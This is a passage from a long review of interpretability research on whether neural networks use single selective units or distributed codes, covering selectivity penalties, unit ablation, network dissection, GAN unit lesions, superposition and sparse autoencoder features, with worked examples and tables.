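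The number α sets how strongly a network's average selectivity affects its loss. If α is −1, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, so training pushes selectivity down. A positive α rewards selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting, using ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small images, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Average selectivity without the penalty | Average selectivity with it | Change in accuracy |
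|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | Up 2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No detectable change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | Down about 1 point |

Penalizing selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 51.57% to 53.60%, so the selectivity it normally develops was lowering its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ResNet20 lost no accuracy when its selectivity was reduced 2.5-fold, and only about two percentage points when it was reduced 20-fold.

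A network with low average selectivity can still contain a few highly selective units, and a localist might reply that it needs only those. That reply works for ResNet18, where an average of 0.22 leaves room for many such units. It is much weaker for ResNet20 after the 20-fold cut. With an average of about 0.01, at most about one unit in 100 could respond to only one class, and only if all the others had no preference at all.

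Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy, contrary to what a localist would hope. Accuracy fell significantly at even the smallest reward that Leavitt and Morcos tried, and at α = 5 it was down to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet. They considered whether two side effects of the reward could explain the drop. The reward left ResNet20 with more dead units, which never respond to anything, but changing the activation function revived them all without restoring accuracy. Units might also have scored as highly selective because they responded to almost no images. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy had already dropped by five points while most units still responded to more than 80% of images.

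### Whether the selectivity had only moved

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Suppose images of class A produce activations of 2 and 1 in two units, while images of class B produce 1 and 2. Each unit has a selectivity of only 1/3, but twice the first activation minus the second gives 3 for A and 0 for B, which is perfectly selective. If this were all the penalty had done, the network would still depend on class-selective signals.

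Leavitt and Morcos ran two checks. The first used canonical correlation analysis, which measures how different two sets of activations are after allowing for any rotation, stretching or shift. Networks with different random starting weights never match exactly, so the researchers used the distance between networks trained with the same penalty as a baseline. They compared it with the distance between penalised and ordinary networks. If the penalty had only rotated the selectivity onto other axes, the two distances would have been about the same. The distance to ordinary networks was greater at every penalty strength for ResNet20, and at all but the weakest for ResNet18.

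This shows that the penalty did more than rotate the activations, but not that it reduced selectivity. For the second check, the researchers searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest class selectivity. The highest selectivity they found fell as the penalty grew stronger, so even the most selective combinations of units became less selective.

The same search also rules out the possibility that the penalised networks lowered their selectivity scores only by adding constants to their activations. The school-bus unit from earlier, with averages of 2.0 and 0.5, has a selectivity of 0.6. Adding 10 to all its activations lowers the score to 1.5 / 22.5, or about 0.07, although the unit still distinguishes buses exactly as well and the next layer can subtract the 10. Leavitt and Morcos removed any such constant by subtracting each direction's lowest value before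 scoring it, so the maximum score would not have fallen if the penalised networks had only added constants.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed however strong the penalty was. Class-selective directions survived there even though single units had become less selective. This is not surprising, because these layers are close to an output that must separate the classes. These image classifiers can do without class-selective units, but they may still need class-selective combinations of units near the output.

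The effect of reducing selectivity also depended on the layer. Penalizing selectivity in only the first three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy and barely changed ResNet20's. Penalizing it in only the last three raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point at best and lowered ResNet20's.

### Selective units early in training

If networks can do without class-selective units, it is unclear why they develop them. To look for an explanation, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, followed ResNet-50 through its training on ImageNet in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). They trained the network, which has four successive groups of layers called modules, for 90 epochs, or passes through the data.

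Selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first epoch, mostly within the first 2,000 batches of images. In the first three modules, it fell quickly over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level. In the last module, it stayed high, at around 0.7.

At different points in training, the researchers removed units from one module at a time, either at random or starting with the most selective. Removing selective units from the first and third modules did more damage early in training than later, and the second module showed the same trend less clearly. Random removal did about the same damage throughout. But in all three modules, random removal did more damage than removing selective units at every stage of training. Removing selective units did more damage than random removal only in the last module, where it did so throughout training.

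Ranadive and colleagues then applied a penalty of α = −20 to the first three modules. Networks that had the penalty from the start performed significantly worse than ordinary ones, while those that had it from epoch 1 or epoch 5 did almost as well. The researchers conclude that selective units are essential during the first epoch and are mostly leftovers after that. They speculate that the network behaves almost linearly at first, so later layers can use class signals from earlier layers as a crude shortcut.

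Calling early selectivity "essential" is too strong, because when the researchers switched the penalty off after four epochs, the network recovered by about epoch 20. A large reward for selectivity during the first four epochs was also harmful, so some of the damage may come from disturbing a network at a delicate stage, whether the disturbance raises or lowers selectivity. The results for the last module are harder to dismiss as evidence against the distributed view, because they come from a finished network and agree with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that late layers benefit least from losing selectivity.

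Selectivity can also have benefits that accuracy does not measure. According to Ranadive and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos found in later work that promoting selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an image that cause mistakes. They also found that reducing selectivity made networks more robust to natural distortions.

*Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposes a method for training against selectivity in neurons that respond to only one concept of any kind. The method aims to train the layers before such a neuron to activate it less for that concept, and the layers after it to function when it is less active.

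### Features, other tasks and larger models

All of these tests measured selectivity for whole classes, such as "beagle". A unit can be very selective for fur or vertical edges and still have low class selectivity, because many classes share those features. Leavitt and Morcos mention a 2018 study by Jumpei Ukita in which removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. Networks may therefore depend on selective feature detectors even if they do not need selective class detectors.

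*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) supports the distributed view, at least in part, using a different feature, the grainy noise in radar images called speckle. The study examined SARMAE, a model that fills in hidden parts of radar images taken from above the Earth. SARMAE is a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches and processes them together. The researchers found 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle even when the model received only part of an image. They then ran the model on a noisy image but gave chosen neurons the activations they would have had on a clean version. If the selective neurons were responsible for the damage from speckle, correcting them should have improved the result.

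Correcting the speckle-selective neurons made the result slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5% of the lost quality. Correcting 64 other neurons, which the researchers had chosen for their estimated effect on the output, recovered 44.1%. When they corrected those 64 and kept the speckle-selective neurons at their noisy values, 96.5% of the improvement remained. Selectivity was again a poor guide to importance. But the neurons in the layer were far from equally important. The 64 were only about 2% of the layer, and replacing their activations with averages also harmed the model on clean images, while doing the same to comparable sets of neurons had almost no effect.

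Experiments on other models also suggest that a network can survive random damage and still depend heavily on a small group of its units. In vision transformers, *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) found that removing random components lowered accuracy by 0.81 percentage points, while removing the same number from circuits linked to a concept lowered it by 33.85. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that some neurons in each layer contribute more than others to specific classes.

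Sometimes that group consists of selective units. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) tested a general-purpose audio model on GTZAN, a collection of music sorted by genre. Silencing 26 neurons that responded specifically to classical music and jazz affected classification more than silencing random neurons did. This is the clearest recent evidence that selectivity can matter, though it concerns the 26 neurons as a group, not any single one.

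Ablating a single unit in a language model can have almost no effect. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a model with individually interpretable units, including one that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating this unit changed the model's next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to redundancy, because training had spread the same feature over many units.

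Larger models may also contain a different mix of units from the classifiers of 2018 and 2020. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) searched separately trained models for "Rosetta neurons", whose activity closely matches that of a neuron in another model. The vision models had up to 5 billion parameters and the language models up to 30 billion. The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by about 60%.

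As models grew, the Rosetta neurons became more selective, while the rest showed little selectivity. One Rosetta neuron could pick out JavaScript almost perfectly from code in several languages. Dravid and colleagues suggest that the most useful features have their own neurons and the others share. The same network would then contain both local and distributed codes. Larger models would have more selective neurons, but the number of mixed neurons, which are the majority, would grow even faster. These measurements cover what the neurons respond to, so they don't show how much a large model would lose without one of them.

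## The case for concept detectors: one unit matters to a few classes

A third position lies between the localist and distributed ones. Its supporters think many hidden units are concept detectors, which respond to something a person could name, such as a bed or snow. Each detector matters to the few classes in which that thing appears, so removing it should greatly lower accuracy on those classes and have little effect on most others.

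Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested whether single units matter to particular classes in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. That same year, Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than others. Zhou and colleagues agreed that removing any one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but they also measured the drop in accuracy for each class.

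Their main network was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One unit in its fifth and last convolutional layer responds most strongly to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class had 200 test images, so the network correctly classified 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms.

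Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs. Another version of AlexNet, trained on ImageNet objects, had a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background. Removing that unit lowered accuracy most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little else in common.

In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when removed individually, though none lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

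### What an average hides

The 365 classes are equally common in the test images, so if one class loses 23 points and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by 23 / 365, or about 0.06 points. The effect depends heavily on the number of classes:

| Loss in one class | Overall loss with 10 classes | With 365 classes | With 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 points | 2.3 points | 0.06 points | 0.02 points |
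| 50 points | 5 points | 0.14 points | 0.05 points |

The same arithmetic shows that the bed unit matters to more than two classes. An overall loss of 0.2 points is equivalent to about 73 points added up over all 365 classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of those, so roughly half of the damage fell elsewhere. (This is only approximate, because the published accuracies are rounded and a few classes improved slightly.)

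Averaging over 1,000 classes can explain why Morcos and colleagues saw so little effect on ImageNet. It is a poor explanation for their CIFAR-10 result, that more selective units tended to matter less, because a large loss in one of only ten classes would be easy to detect.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in their overall figures. The more selective a unit was, the less its removal hurt overall accuracy and the more it hurt the worst-affected class. How closely a unit matched a labelled concept also predicted the damage to that class, but less well than selectivity did, presumably because concepts such as beds are useful to several classes.

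They also trained a simple classifier to predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most, using the units of three copies of AlexNet, and tested it on the units of two others. It predicted the right class for 38.1% of units from their class selectivity and for 38.7% from their match with labelled concepts. Adding a third measure and combining all three raised this only to 39.1%, so the measures seem to carry much the same information. A random guess among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, so a unit's responses are strongly related to its role, but the classifier was still wrong for about three units in five.

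### Units compared with random directions

Looking at the worst-affected class can be misleading because, with 365 classes, some class will probably do noticeably worse after almost any change to the network. Zhou and colleagues therefore needed to know how much damage an arbitrary lesion of the same size would do.

They removed random directions instead of units. A direction is a weighted combination of units, and removing it subtracts the layer's activity along that combination. If a picture of a bedroom produces activations of 4 and 0 in two units, removing the first unit leaves 0 and 0. Removing the direction halfway between the two units leaves 2 and −2, so half of the first unit's signal survives. In a layer of 256 units where only one is active, removing a random direction would lower that unit's activation by only 1/256 on average.

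Removing a unit did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing a random direction, both in AlexNet and in the newer ResNet18. If the network mixed its information about classes evenly across the layer, a unit would be just another direction, and removing it would do no more harm than removing a random one. Choosing the worst-affected class doesn't explain the difference, because the same choice was made for random directions. Removing units also reduced overall accuracy slightly more, but Zhou and colleagues had to magnify that difference a thousandfold to make it visible on a graph. A random direction is a weak comparison, though, and the experiment did not include directions chosen to match a concept.

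### Training changes how much one unit matters

Adding batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet left its accuracy about the same but made single-unit lesions less damaging to individual classes. This may help explain the disagreement over CIFAR-10, since Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization in their convolutional networks by default, whereas the basic AlexNet in the scene experiments had none.

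Dropout had a stronger effect. When Zhou and colleagues silenced a random half of the last convolutional layer's feature maps at each training step, the network became about 2% less accurate, but losing any one of those maps did much less damage. Fewer units in the layer matched a nameable concept. Lesions to the preceding layer became more damaging, which suggests that some of the class-specific information had moved there.

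Gale and colleagues found the opposite in their small networks, where dropout produced more localist units. Spare copies could explain why a single lesion does less damage after dropout, but not why fewer units match a concept. The difference probably comes from the data, since photographs of a scene don't share a block of identical bits that one unit could detect.

### Matching units to concepts

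Calling something a "bed unit" because its favourite pictures contain beds relies on someone's judgement. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a score. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect images in which people have marked what appears at each pixel. The set covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes.
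2. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that a unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area where this region and the concept overlap by the total area that the two cover. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.
5. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

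If a unit's active region covers 100 pixels, a bed covers 300 and they share 80, the two cover 320 pixels in total and the score is 80 / 320 = 0.25. The cut-off of 0.04 is very lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if about 8% of each overlaps the other. Some leniency is reasonable because the active region is so small that even a perfect detector of something that fills 5% of all pixels could score only about 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank.

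The labels agree moderately well with human judgement. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, people found a consistent meaning for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted only 37%, partly because the label set has few names for the simple patterns that early units detect.

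Before Zhou and colleagues applied random rotations to lesions, Bau and colleagues had used them to replace the 256 units of that layer with 256 random directions at right angles to each other. The rotated layer contains the same information, and a suitably adjusted next layer could use it equally well, but the random directions matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did. Nameable units are therefore a product of training, and dividing up the same activity arbitrarily would not reveal as many.

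Networks also develop more concept detectors when a layer is wider. Tripling the layer to 768 units and simplifying the output stage produced many more detectors at almost the same accuracy. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added detectors for few new concepts.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises two objections to dissection. First, only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, so most of what people can name in a picture has no detector. Second, a match does not show that the network uses the unit for that concept. The second objection is right about dissection alone, which is why it helps to combine dissection with ablation.

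### Ski resorts without snow

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, combined the two in VGG-16, a larger convolutional network trained on the same 365 scenes. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

One unit responded to airplanes, though the training data had no airplane label, only scenes such as airfields and hangars. Its score was just 0.09, but a threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

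For each scene, the researchers removed units one at a time and ranked them by how much damage each removal did. They used the training images for the ranking and separate images to measure the effect of removing whole groups, so the results do not merely reflect chance in the choice of units. The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

The results come from two tests. In one, the network distinguishes ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two sides weighted equally, so guessing scores 50%. In the other, it chooses among all 365 scene classes, where guessing scores 0.27%.

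| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing four units, fewer than 1% of the layer, eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over guessing on ski resorts. Removing 20 eliminated nearly all of it. Ski resorts are typical of the 365 scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on its two-way test to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

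The last row shows that the 20 units are nearly sufficient as well as necessary, but only for an easy task. Telling a ski resort from an average scene mostly requires detecting snow and mountains. The network can do little else with only those units, as the 2.1% figure shows.

Adversarial attacks provide further evidence. Bau and colleagues altered a picture of a ski resort so that the network labelled it a bedroom, though the change was too small for a person to notice. The attack lowered the activity of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised the activity of the bed, head and sofa units. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activity changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original scene or the false one.

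### A better ranking, and some units that matter to everything

Removing units one at a time can miss the contribution of a unit that has a backup. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, reduced this problem with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. They removed a network's filters one after another in a random order, recorded how much accuracy fell with each removal, and averaged each filter's drop over many orders. A filter with a backup gets credit in the orders where the backup is removed first.

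They applied this to Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters, using mean ablation. For each of four example classes, including zebras and dumbbells, removing 40 filters left the network almost unable to recognise the class but kept overall accuracy intact. Removing 20 filters cut accuracy on carousels to 8%. One important filter for zebras responds to diagonal stripes. Two of the important filters for dumbbells respond to dumbbell shapes and to people with visible arms, who often appear in pictures of dumbbells.

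The intact overall accuracy is less impressive than it seems, because Ghorbani and Zou had excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to it. Removing the top 10 of these general filters lowered overall accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, whereas removing 20 random filters made no difference. Many of the general filters are in early layers and respond to simple properties such as black and white or vertical stripes. The claim that each unit matters to a few classes therefore applies mainly to later layers.

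### Removing trees from pictures

The effects of ablating units in an image generator can be seen directly in its images. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to turn random numbers into realistic images. They matched units to objects in the generated images, then set groups of units to zero.

In a generator that produces pictures of churches, removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the area covered by trees by 53.3%, according to the 2020 study. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Nearly half of the tree area remained, which is unsurprising because these generators often have many units for one object. In a generator that produces living rooms, 65 of the 512 units in a layer matched sofas.

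Some objects were easier to remove than others. In pictures of conference rooms, removing 20 units chosen for the object erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or fewer. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs and a bedroom must have windows.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, found something similar in a network that generates faces. Removing a group of filters for brown hair made the hair blond, and removing a group for teeth turned open smiles into closed ones. When they removed the filters for both eyes and teeth, the smile closed neatly but a dark patch appeared around the eyes. A face can have different hair or a closed mouth, but the network has no good substitute for eyes. The effect of a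 lesion therefore depends on what the rest of the network can produce instead, as well as on how the network stores the missing feature.

Activating units has equally uneven effects. Turning on 20 door units added a door to a building, in a size and style that suited it, but did nothing in the sky or on a tree, so these units are sufficient for a door only where a door makes sense. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Units of GANs*, traced the same change through the later layers and found that its effects were larger near buildings.

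A missing object is also weak evidence that the generator has lost all knowledge of it. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that switching off one neuron can stop a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, from copying certain training images. *Finding DoRI* (2025), however, concludes that such methods fail to remove the memorised images.

### Shared parts

Lesions to image classifiers show that each scene depends on a small set of units, and that these sets overlap. The results don't fit a code with one unit per class, in which removing one unit would eliminate recognition of ski resorts and affect nothing else. They also don't fit a code that spreads every scene evenly over the layer, in which removing 20 of the 512 units would hardly affect any scene.

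Some of the overlap is unavoidable, because 20 important units for each of 365 scenes makes 7,300 places, and there are only 512 units to fill them. The average unit is therefore among the top 20 for about 14 scenes. The damage to other scenes confirms that units are shared. Removing the 20 ski resort units lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points, equivalent to a total of about 256 points across all the scenes. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of these, so more than half of the loss fell on other scenes.

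In the 2020 study, units that ranked among the top four in importance for many scenes matched concepts better than units that were important to only one scene or none. A localist who hoped to find a unit dedicated to each scene would expect the opposite.

Classes share units in other networks too. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, Dixit and colleagues found that digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, depend on many of the same neurons. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, the model used the same 26 neurons for classical music and jazz, and silencing them made it better at recognising country and pop.

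The number of units a class depends on varies with how the network is trained. Dixit and colleagues trained digit networks with 200 hidden neurons, with and without penalties on large weights. Removing the 40 most important neurons reduced the penalised networks to chance accuracy, but the unpenalised networks still classified about half of the digits correctly.

This code is distributed for scenes but closer to local for their parts, such as snow or beds. The letter layer of the 1981 reading model codes letters in a roughly similar way, though it has one clean unit per letter, whereas VGG-16 has several units for airplanes. One of those units scores 0.09, low enough for researchers to dispute whether such units should be called "object detectors".

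## The case for directions instead of units

A fourth view is that the unit is often the wrong thing to study, because a network can store a feature as a direction, meaning a particular combination of activity across many units, rather than in any single unit. The other three views, held by localists, supporters of distributed codes and supporters of concept detectors, all focus on individual units.

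### Features as directions

You can plot the activations of a layer with two units as a point on a sheet of paper, with one axis per unit. The same plot for a layer with 500 units has 500 axes. A feature is a property of the input, such as a dog's snout, and the more strongly it is present, the further the point moves in the feature's direction. One unit represents the feature by itself if that direction follows an axis, while several units represent it together if the direction is diagonal.

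*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In a famous result, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave numbers close to those for "queen". The embeddings therefore have a direction for gender, though no single number has to encode it.

Some units in image classifiers do line up with one feature. Others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and in the language models that Elhage and colleagues had studied, clean units seemed rare. Their explanation is superposition: a network that needs more features than it has units stores them in overlapping directions. (Despite the name, this is a different idea from the superposition catastrophe.)

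A layer with n units has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, so one feature's presence makes others seem slightly present. This interference does little harm if features are rare, and a function such as ReLU can remove small errors by turning negative values into zero.

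Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

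### Three features in two units

A smaller example shows what superposition does to lesions. Three features share two units, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. In the intact network, when only one feature is present, it scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, which ReLU sets to 0. The next table shows the scores after each lesion.

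| Unit set to zero | Feature present | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | A is lost |
| Unit 1 | B | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | correct |
| Unit 1 | C | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 | correct |
| Unit 2 | A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | correct |
| Unit 2 | B | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | B ties with C |
| Unit 2 | C | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | C ties with B |

Zeroing unit 1 erases A and leaves B and C readable at 75% strength. Zeroing unit 2 leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable.

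Unit 1 supplies a quarter of the signal for B and a quarter for C, although it looks very much like a grandmother cell for A. Only A makes its activation positive, removing it makes the network lose only A, and switching it on by itself produces exactly the pattern for A. The ablation result depends on testing one feature at a time. B and C together add up to (−1, 0), a pattern that uses only unit 1, so zeroing that unit erases both when they appear together.

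Rotating all three directions by 45 degrees leaves the intact network working exactly as well as before, because the angles between the features do not change. But zeroing unit 1 now makes the network fail only on B, and zeroing unit 2 makes it fail only on C. An experimenter would conclude that the network has a "B unit" and a "C unit", although it has neither. In a layer like this, which features seem to have their own units depends only on where the axes lie.

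### How many features can be active at once

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions to represent red, green and blue. A dark red, with one-third red and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two-thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three colours can be present, every mixture has its own point.

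Their general model has d units and n features, each either on or off. The network estimates which features are on by computing

ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x lists the active features, the columns of W are their directions, and b is a set of offsets, usually negative, that cancels the interference. The estimate succeeds if its non-zero entries are exactly the active features.

If the directions are well spread out and the active features are chosen at random, this almost always works for up to roughly d / log n active features. A guarantee for every possible combination holds only up to roughly √d. In one arrangement of 50 features in 25 units, the formula guarantees success for any three active features, although the network correctly identifies six in one case. A layer can therefore store far more features than it has units if only a few are active at a time.

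### Moving the lesion from units to features

To ablate a feature, researchers first have to find its direction. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained on the model's activations. It represents each set of activations as a long list of learned features, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and reconstructs the original activations by adding up the directions of the active features. One public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, uses about 16,000 features per layer to describe 2,304 activations.

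Suppose A and B are both present in the three-feature example, which puts the layer at (0.5, 0.87). A perfect autoencoder would give A and B scores of 1 and C a score of 0. Setting B to zero subtracts (−0.5, 0.87) and leaves (1, 0), which is A. Zeroing unit 2 would also remove B, but it would leave A with a score of 0.5 instead of 1.

Real autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly. The Gemma set that Li and Subramani used left between 6% and 53% of the variance in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. They added this remainder back unchanged so that the model would otherwise behave normally. Any part of a concept that the autoencoder did not capture is therefore still present after the lesion.

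### Whether one learned feature is one concept

The grandmother question now applies to features: does one learned feature represent one concept, and does removing it affect only that concept?

Removing a single feature can have a clear, narrow effect. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) removed features that its method had flagged as meaningful and measured the effect on the text that activated each one most. The model's score for the word that the removed feature most promotes changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a comparable feature without a clear meaning changed the same score by 0.02 to 0.12.

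Removing a whole behaviour is harder, though, than changing one word's score. In a preliminary check, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour known to depend on it. The likely reason is the same as for units. An autoencoder can split a concept over several features, so ablating one leaves the others intact.

Removing several features together works better. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine features cut a language model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. The effect varied widely between feature sets, and the weakest set lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points. Some features also recurred across tasks.

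*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes a measure called ablation specificity, which shows how selectively an ablation affects its target. The test uses an input with only one known feature, removes the learned feature that matches it, and divides the drop in the target's output by the average change in all the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means that the target's output changed about as much as the others. The study warns that a learned feature can point in exactly the right direction and still fail this test. But the test doesn't check whether the same ablation would impair the output for a different feature when that feature is present.

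Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of concept removal in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They listed the 80 most active units in Gemma 2 2B for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the listed units were common to all four, compared with about 18% for autoencoder features, so the learned features were less mixed but still far from exclusive.

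They then tried to remove one concept while sparing the others, making 40 comparisons across four autoencoders, five datasets and two measures of success. Full zeroing, the usual form of ablation, gained little from the move to features, which beat the model's own units in only 19 of the 40. On parts of speech, zeroing the features reduced accuracy on the target concept no more than on the others. Features did better than units in 38 of the 40 comparisons with a gentler method, which reduces an activation according to how likely it is to have come from the target concept.

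### Units as a natural basis

Defenders of units reply that the axes are special in many layers, because a function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately and its result depends on where the axes lie. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If you first rotate the point by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). Rotating the features in such a layer therefore generally changes what the network computes, so training may favor features that line up with units.

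Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and stress that it encourages alignment but doesn't guarantee it. The three-feature example has no privileged basis, because its units can be negative and nothing acts on them one at a time. The same is true of a language model's running internal state, which also has no privileged basis. But the model's neurons are in processing blocks called MLP blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The reply also fits the random-rotation test by Bau and colleagues, in which arbitrary directions matched far fewer concepts than units did.

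This weakens some of the evidence against units. The "neurons" that Fereidouni and colleagues compared with features were coordinates of the running state, where there is the least reason to expect single units to be meaningful. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) also examined the outputs of whole layers, in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. It used hospital records to look for units tied to a single type of diagnosis. The best unit scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means that a unit stands out for only one type, so the search found moderately selective units but no grandmother cell.

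### Neurons compared with learned features

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers", which call for a singular or plural verb. They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values, to find how many units the model needed to prefer the right verb as strongly as before.

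Earlier studies had used the combined output of each MLP block as the baseline for units. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the necessary set about 100 times smaller. With a better ranking method as well, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost perfectly, which matched autoencoder features. Removing just those neurons eliminated nearly all of the preference.

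A single neuron could also have a large effect. The researchers asked the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They could make the model favour the state over the capital in most cases by scaling one neuron's activation.

Li and Subramani compared neurons with features across six tasks in Gemma 2 2B. For each task, they removed the neurons or features that ranked among the most important in at least half of the examples.

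| | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Average number removed | 2,242 | 226 |
| Extra accuracy lost on the set's own task, compared with removing other tasks' sets | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Share of the important units in one example that belong to the task's common set | 9.4% | 17.3% |

Features were no more specific to a task than neurons were. Ablating features did the same damage as ablating ten times as many neurons, but much of that difference comes from the selection rule. For each example, the researchers took the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons, but only the top 10% of the 10,700 to 31,100 features whose activity differed between the original input and an altered version.

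Both kinds of unit also varied between examples of the same task. In one task, the model had to choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence. Removing all 256 features common to most examples did not reduce accuracy, yet removing the top features for each sentence made the right name far less likely. The common features probably represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence.

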